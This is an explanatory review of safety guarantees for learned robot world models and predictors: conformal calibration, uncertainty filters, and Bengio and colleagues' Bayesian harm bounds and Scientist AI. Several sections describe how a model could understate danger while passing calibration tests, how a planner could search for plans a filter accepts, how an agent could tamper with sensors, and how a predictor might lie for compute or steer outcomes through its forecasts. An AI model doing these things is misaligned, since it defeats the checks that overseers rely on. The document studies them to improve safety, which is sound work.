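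These numbers are lower than an ordinary statistical test would require. To show with 95% confidence that a fixed warning system misses less than 5% of dangerous cases, a tester needs 59 dangerous cases with no misses. Conformal calibration needs only 19 because its guarantee is weaker. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, not for each set. With 999 cases and an α of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that the threshold accepts more than 0.1% of unsafe plans and a 5% chance that it accepts more than 0.3%.

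The guarantee holds no matter how bad the model is. If the scores were random numbers, the filter would still accept at most a fraction α of the unsafe plans, but it would accept just as small a fraction of the safe ones. With a better model, the filter rejects fewer safe plans.

Developers often have no recorded failures, so they calibrate on successful runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for a two-armed robot. This method bounds how often a normal run sets off a false alarm, but not how many failures the detector misses.

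### Rice in an opaque bottle

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests conformal calibration on a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle is either empty or filled with rice, and spilling more than five grains counts as a failure. One world model uses only camera images, and another also uses a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

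In 50 runs with a filled bottle, the camera-only model gave a failure probability under 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch gave a probability that low to only one sequence that caused a spill.

Any uncertain model seems optimistic if we look only at spills, and even a perfect camera-only model could not detect whether the bottle was full. The bottle was empty in half of the training runs, so a calibrated camera-only model would forecast about a 50% chance of a spill for a tilt that always spills from a full bottle. Forecasts under 20% suggest that the model really is optimistic, but proving it would require comparing them with similar tilts that caused no spill.

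Kim and colleagues used the 50 spills to calibrate both models with an α of 12%. Since 0.12 × 51 is 6.12, the threshold was the sixth-lowest score. Each filter then ran 50 times with a filled bottle and 50 times with an empty one. The robot stopped pouring if the predicted failure probability reached the threshold.

| Model | Threshold | Filled bottle, pours allowed | Empty bottle, pours allowed |
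|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.02 | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 0.24 | 14% | 60% |

Both filters let through seven of 50 spills (14%), close to the target of 12%. With 50 calibration cases, the true rate for a particular threshold could easily be from 5% to 22%.

The camera-only filter achieved this by blocking almost every pour. It blocked 82% of the harmless pours, compared with 40% for the filter with touch, and allowed pours from empty bottles about as rarely as from filled ones. Calibration corrected the threshold but gave the model no information about what was in the bottle.

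The 12% is also not the probability that an accepted pour will spill. If half the bottles were full, the camera-only filter would accept 14 spills for every 18 harmless pours, so 44% of accepted pours would spill. With touch, 19% would spill. The model's own probabilities are unchanged, and a threshold of 0.02 does not mean the risk at that point is 2%.

### Danger that the camera cannot show

Kim and colleagues call the problem with the rice a prediction gap, because the camera shows a spill once it happens but not whether one is coming. In an estimation gap, the sensors do not show whether the situation is already dangerous. To study estimation gaps, they had the robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate without letting the wax exceed 72°C. The wax's temperature is hard to judge from an ordinary camera image.

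For the wax, the ordinary camera removed an estimated 22% or more of the uncertainty about current safety, and an infrared camera removed at least 80%. For the rice, the ordinary camera removed at least 96%. A classifier using ordinary camera images of the wax was still right 87% of the time, so its accuracy did not reveal the camera's limitations.

In the wax task, the robot's default plan was to leave the pan on the hotplate, and a learned safety filter could override it. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20 with the ordinary camera alone. A better threshold would not have fixed this, because the filter had not learned that lifting the pan was the right response.

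Kim and colleagues then trained a third world model to predict both ordinary and infrared images from the ordinary camera alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Ordinary images still did not show the temperature, so the filter acted earlier and at more varied temperatures than the one with infrared input. But the model had apparently learned how lifting the pan affects the heat.

In a simulation, a vehicle had to leave a hot area before it overheated, but the ordinary camera showed burn marks only after the vehicle left. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle in the hot area, where it overheated without visible burns.

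### Does a model's uncertainty indicate danger?

Calibrating a filter on recorded failures can't prepare it for a kind of failure that nobody has recorded. Some researchers therefore use the model's uncertainty as a warning. They train several predictors on the same data and measure the predictors' disagreement, which tends to be greatest where the data are scarce.

Disagreement among predictors is not a failure probability. If all the predictors have learned that an action leads to a crash half the time, they agree perfectly even though the action is very dangerous. They can also disagree about something harmless, such as where a cushion will land.

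In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) treated unfamiliar situations as failures, along with the failures their world model had learned to recognize. They set the limit on disagreement by conformal calibration on familiar data, which guarantees that the filter will rarely flag familiar situations but does not bound the failure rate.

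In their main simulated test, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Share of actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

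Adding uncertainty reduced failures by a third but led to far more interventions. The filter also reduced failures on a physical robot that replayed 50 action sequences known to topple a Jenga tower.

A study in *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) had very different results. A simulated robot crossed an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using distance measurements from a laser scanner. The planner penalized each candidate path based on either disagreement among predictors or another sign of danger. With no penalty, 26% of runs ended in a collision.

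| Basis of the penalty | Collisions, light penalty | Collisions, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Model's uncertainty | 30% | 34% |
| Predictor trained on past collisions | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 4% | 1% |

With 200 runs per setting, the rise from 26% to 34% might be due to chance, but there is no sign that penalizing uncertainty helped. Uncertainty was only weakly correlated with closeness to an obstacle (0.11). Near moving obstacles, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.06), because the model could predict their motion well once it had observed them. Penalizing uncertainty therefore steered the robot towards predictable places, including places next to obstacles.

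The two studies are compatible. In Seo and colleagues' tests, many dangerous actions were unfamiliar, and the filter also had a separate detector for known failures. In Wang's arena, the obstacles were familiar, so the model's uncertainty could be low for a path that led straight into one. Wang limits the finding to settings where the robot sees only part of the situation and a small change in its path can cause a collision. Wang recommends checking how well any warning signal predicts failures before a planner uses it. In the arena, the area under the ROC curve was 0.60 for uncertainty and 0.97 for the predictor trained on collisions.

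A model's uncertainty can also fall while its predictions get worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started a common type of world model from unfamiliar states in four simulated movement tasks and had it predict 50 steps ahead. Disagreement started high but soon fell to the level for familiar states, even as the errors in the predicted body positions grew. The predictions tended to drift back towards situations from training. The predicted rewards were also too high, probably because the robot was doing well in most of those situations.

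Seo and colleagues saw an extreme case, in which an imagined car entered an area missing from the training data and instantly reappeared somewhere safe. They therefore measured the uncertainty of each step rather than of the state it led to. Their method correctly identified 95% of unsafe states in a simple driving task, compared with 56% for a method based only on the resulting states.

### New policies and changed conditions

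The rice filter's guarantee applies to spills like the 50 in the calibration set, caused by the same policy. A policy that poured faster might cause more spills that the model rates below 0.02. A planner could also defeat the filter by searching for a plan that it accepts. If each of ten spilling pours had an independent 12% chance of acceptance, the filter would accept at least one 72% of the time.

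Even when nothing changes, a filter's average miss rate can meet its limit while the filter fails badly in some conditions. Suppose a tenth of all spills happen in dim light. A filter that misses all of these and 2% of the others misses 11.8% overall, which is within a 12% limit. Misses can also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues note that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but could matter to a company with a large fleet.

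Worn hardware, drifting sensors or a new setting can also invalidate the guarantee. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds runs with altered images or instructions to the training and calibration data to prepare failure detectors for such changes. This improved detection in simulation and on physical robots, but it does not restore the formal guarantee for arbitrary changes. Restoring the guarantee requires unsafe cases from the new conditions, at least another 999 for an α of 0.1%.

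## Whether a model could understate danger and still pass

A model could give correct failure probabilities for all but one in 100,000 queries, and for those rare queries predict a 0.1% chance of harm when the true chance is 50%. A random test of 10,000 queries would include none of them about 90% of the time, and a tester would need about 300,000 queries to be 95% sure of including at least one.

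If a model predicts a 0.1% chance of harm for every query, and this is correct except for one query in 100,000 where the chance is 50%, a test of 10,000 queries will probably not reveal the problem even if it includes one of the exceptions. About ten of the other queries will end in harm anyway, and an eleventh harmful outcome would look like chance. With unlimited data, the frequency of harm would be 0.1005%, so the model would look almost perfectly calibrated. Yet a service that answered a billion queries would receive about 10,000 of the exceptions. The model's predictions would imply ten harmful outcomes among them, but about 5,000 would occur.

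A calibration test also doesn't show whether the exceptions come from a gap in the training data or from forecasts shaped to bring about a result. Some researchers therefore try to show, from how a model is built, that it is unlikely to understate danger.

### Passing without any knowledge

In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of events without knowing anything about what causes them. The forecaster only has to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, and to choose forecasts partly at random.

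In a simple version of the method, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each. Suppose it has forecast a 30% chance of rain on 100 days and 36 were wet, six too many. It has also forecast 40% on another 100 days and 37 were wet, three too few. For the next day, it picks 30% with a probability of one third and 40% with a probability of two thirds. If it rains, a forecast of 30% adds to the excess of wet days, but a forecast of 40% reduces the shortage. If it stays dry, the opposite happens. With these odds, the two effects nearly cancel out on average, whether or not it rains.

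Such a pair of neighboring forecasts always exists unless one of the tallies is already exactly right, because a forecast of 0% can never have too few wet days and a forecast of 100% can never have too many. Over time, the observed frequencies come close to the forecasts, even though the forecaster uses only the tallies. The forecasts must be random, because an opponent who could predict every one could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise.

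Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends beyond calibration tests. If events can follow any pattern, an ignorant forecaster can pass any finite test that a perfectly informed one is almost sure to pass, by using a random strategy suited to that test.

Testers can detect a model that understates danger but passes a calibration test by comparing its Brier score with another forecaster's. In a town where it rains every other day, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who knows the pattern scores 0. But this works only if the other forecaster knows more than the model.

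The strategy also fails if the tester withholds the outcomes until the model has made all its forecasts, because the model then has no tallies to correct. A world model with fixed weights faces this kind of test. A model that always repeated the base rate could still pass, so the tester has to check discrimination as well. A system that engineers keep recalibrating on recent outcomes is harder to judge, since its good record may come from the corrections alone.

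None of these tests would find the hidden exceptions if the sample happened to leave them out.

### Using the most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for an upper bound on the probability of harm that holds even when the correct theory of the world is unknown. It assumes that one of several competing theories is correct. Following the majority could understate the danger, because most of the theories could be wrong. Using the highest probability of harm that any theory gives would never understate it, but a single implausible theory could then block every action.

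Their compromise is to weigh the theories by the evidence. By Bayes' rule, a theory's weight is proportional to its initial weight, called the prior, times the probability it gave to the data. The bound then comes from the most alarming theory that still has a reasonable weight. Take three theories about one action:

| Theory | Weight after the evidence | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
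| B | 25% | 20% |
| C | 5% | 90% |

The weighted average is about 10%. If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, the method multiplies the two columns and picks the theory with the largest product. Theory B has the largest product, so the bound is 20%.

The proof takes two steps. Write w for a theory's weight and h for its probability of harm. The chosen theory has the largest product, so

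w(chosen) × h(chosen) ≥ w(true) × h(true)

With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight, so h(chosen) must be at least h(true). The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. If theory C in the table were true, the bound of 20% would be far too low.

A second bound covers observations that depend on one another or on the agent's own earlier choices. The method ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. Then

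true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, this holds at every moment and for every action with probability at least 1 − δ. Misleading data can reduce the true theory's weight, but the chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

The bound depends heavily on α. In the table, all three theories remain at α = 0.04, and the bound is 90%. At α = 0.1, C drops out and the bound is 20%. At α = 0.3, only A remains and the bound is 1%.

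### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated bandit, a gambling machine with ten levers whose payouts the agent has to learn. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features, and its average payout was the number of its features that belonged to a hidden set. The 1,024 possible sets served as the theories. A payout that was too high made the machine explode and ended the episode, which otherwise lasted up to 25 turns. A guardrail blocked any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a limit.

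With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every lever, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few levers and explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average of the theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of levers with a true 50% chance of an explosion. Across all levers, it overestimated the danger more often than the theorem required, but those overestimates came from the less dangerous levers. Someone who checked only how often the bound held overall would have missed the underestimates on the more dangerous ones.

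This doesn't contradict the theorem. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing if α is above 1 in 1,024, and a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 20,000. In the experiment, values that small make the guardrail block nearly everything.

Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was too high, at 10%. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 turns would be 93%.

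### What the bound assumes

The bound assumes that the true theory is among the candidates from the start. If none of a delivery robot's theories includes ice, even the one that predicts the most danger may greatly understate the risk. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft that the forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against text written with language models, still makes a fair objection. To verify the assumption, a developer would already need to know that the model describes the world well enough to predict harm, which is much of what the bound was supposed to show.

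Bengio and colleagues list other open problems. Calculating exact weights for realistic sets of theories takes too much computation, so a neural network would have to estimate them. An agent might then learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates. The researchers also have no upper bound on how much the method can overstate harm.

The method offers some protection against tampering. Until someone tampers with a robot's fall sensor, the theory that harm means a fall and the theory that harm means a recorded fall fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the method will probably keep both. If tampering is also harmful under the theory that harm means a fall, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

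### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

If a neural network estimates the weights, its errors could favor some result. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that the right kind of training makes this very unlikely. Their design, Scientist AI, comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio leads. Its central component is a predictor that takes a statement and some context and outputs the probability that the statement is true.

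An honest predictor has been defined as one that is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answers depend on its prior, its data and the kinds of theories it can represent, but not on the effects those answers might have. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from weighing all the theories by the evidence. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or the computation may stop too soon.

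Ordinary text is a poor source for such a predictor because people write to persuade as well as to inform. The design therefore labels most text as a record of what someone said. For example, the data might record that the Flat Earth Society made a certain claim in 2025, without labeling the claim as true. When the predictor learns to explain such a record, it must also assign a probability to the claim itself. Users can then ask whether something is true as well as whether a person would say it.

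One objection is that the predictor might never learn to separate truth from common opinion in politics or psychology, where many judgments about harm belong. Nearly all the data in these fields are records of what people said, while verified facts come mostly from mathematics, computing and science. Bengio and colleagues reply that training should favor explanations in terms of facts because one fact can explain many different statements, but they present this as an assumption to test. Their paper also specifies what the labeling must achieve but gives no finished procedure for it.

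The network might also contain knowledge that its answers don't reflect. The design includes an "explainer" that proposes intermediate statements in plain language, and the predictor gives each one a probability. These statements affect the final answer, so people can inspect at least part of the reasoning. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, since some of what a network has learned may be impossible to put into words.

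Another result concerns overconfidence. One version covers queries for which the predictor gives a probability below 1% although the Bayesian answer is above 2%. The share of such queries falls to zero as training continues. However, the proof assumes that the predictor's answers approach the Bayesian ones on the queries people actually ask, which is already most of what one would want to establish. After any finite amount of training, a few overconfident answers may also remain, as in the model with one exception in 100,000. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't settle whether a model is safe.

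### Training that ignores what a forecast brings about

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* shows how a reward for accuracy can become a reward for changing the world. In its example, a footballer playing for Brazil could predict that Brazil will lose and then make sure of it by playing badly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described a more extreme case, in which a system rewarded during training for all its future accuracy might lie now to obtain more computing power, or to make the world simpler and so easier to predict.

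Under the proposed remedy, "consequence invariance", the training objective may compare the predictor's answers with a fixed set of past data, but training must not reward or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause. This excludes reinforcement learning from the effects of the predictor's answers, and choosing among saved versions of a model by how well they perform after release. The predictor can still forecast the effects of an action or of its own answers.

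Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the predictor's released forecast if that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor that forecasts 75% when the number is below ten and 25% when it is above ten would be perfectly calibrated, but it would also drive the number to ten and keep it nearby.

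Bengio and colleagues' formal condition uses symmetry to rule this out. If the number starts at zero, an upward path and its mirror image are equally likely beforehand, so a predictor that meets the condition must treat them alike. Any pull towards 10 on one side of zero must come with an equal pull towards −10 on the other, so the predictor can't drive the number to 10 from every starting point. It could still hold the number near 10 if chance took it upwards first, or near −10 if chance took it downwards. The condition would also allow a predictor to hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also say that the condition is hard to verify from a system's outputs, and that they have not fully worked out how it relates to the informal rule against rewarding effects.

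To handle self-fulfilling forecasts, the system predicts what would happen if it released each of several possible answers. If more than one would come true, separate code chooses between them by rules that people can audit. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes making these predictions accurate as an open problem.

Critics have asked whether goals could arise without any reward for effects. According to a comment on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, the post argues that a model that pursues goals is likely to be the best predictor because pursuing goals is such a general ability. Another commenter objects that developers make predictors by fitting them to past observations, not by confining an existing agent and ordering it to predict. That is true, but it doesn't show what kind of model the fitting will produce. Bengio and colleagues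 do not claim that a goal-directed process inside the network is impossible, but they argue that it could do serious harm only through a very rare pattern of errors.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Before the system releases an answer, it uses the same predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise that probability too much, the system withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the figure.

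A predictor counts as dangerous if its use, even with this guardrail, raises the log odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. To get past the guardrail, it would have to understate the harm, and for most large-scale harms it would have to do so many times. The main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues define C and R by sorting all possible predictors into bands of similar training loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the Bayesian ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C is a trillion, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative.

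The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that predictors with goals occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The 2026 paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages per user. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

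By the same figures, 1% of predictors could cause a harm that needed only one error. The argument is meant for harms that require many understatements or very large ones, so it gives little reassurance about a hidden exception that would let one person obtain one working poison recipe.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because errors often share a cause. If one predictor in 1,000 had a flaw that made it rate every message in a certain style as safe, and that flaw alone could produce all 10,000 errors, then 1 in 1,000 predictors would be dangerous. The driving models that seldom generated a crash made the same kind of error across many scenes. Bengio and colleagues say the calculation is only illustrative and their theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors correspond to changes in the network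 that barely affect its training loss.

Counting possible networks can be a poor guide to what training will find, so the rarity of models that understate danger among random networks isn't enough to rule them out. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them. Most networks that could fit the training data would do badly on new data, but the ones that training produces usually do well.

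The reply is that training finds accurate predictors because the loss measures accuracy, not success at causing harm. Any concentration on dangerous predictors would have to come from an accidental link between danger and something training responds to. This is a good reason to expect C to be smaller than under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give a value for C.

Bengio and colleagues say that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would disprove the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. They also suggest testing whether quantities such as gradients can be used to identify stand-ins for dangerous predictors within a band. If they can, C may be large. The paper reports no results from such tests.

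### What the argument leaves out

The theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by what would actually happen. A predictor whose data included no icy trips could match its target exactly, count as safe and still send a robot onto the ice. Bengio and colleagues exclude such mistakes, whether caused by missing data or too little computation. They also assume that nobody has chosen the data or the prior to steer the result.

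A further assumption is that the guardrail would be adequate if the predictor were perfect, but many small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log odds of a disaster by 0.01, and the increases added together, a probability of one in a million would become about 2%. The guardrail could still approve every answer because it checks them one at a time. A developer would need a limit on total risk over the whole period of use, and the paper leaves the details to future work.

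Withholding an answer must also be the safe choice. That is a reasonable assumption for a question about toxins but not for a sepsis alarm, because a patient can die if the alarm doesn't sound.

The argument in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) does not cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to cause harm, isolated honest mistakes, or larger systems that use the predictor to act. The paper describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

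*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on LessWrong, raises two objections that partly concern these gaps. The first is that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building a dangerous agent. The guardrail should catch this, but only if the predictor predicts the danger. The second is that a system can't learn cause and effect without acting or making assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The original poster answered that such a system would only index existing human knowledge.

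In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio answers that the predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what followed. This meets part of the objection, since records of actions contain more information about causes than passive observations do. But the records may not include the action a planner is considering. If the data fit two causal theories equally well, an honest predictor should give weight to both, and its estimate of the harm may still be too low.

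The theorem also applies only to a predictor trained from scratch. In the interview, Bengio said that fine-tuning an existing model by the same method would lose the guarantee. LawZero still plans to start with fine-tuning because it is much cheaper, and to measure whether deceptive behavior declines as it continues.
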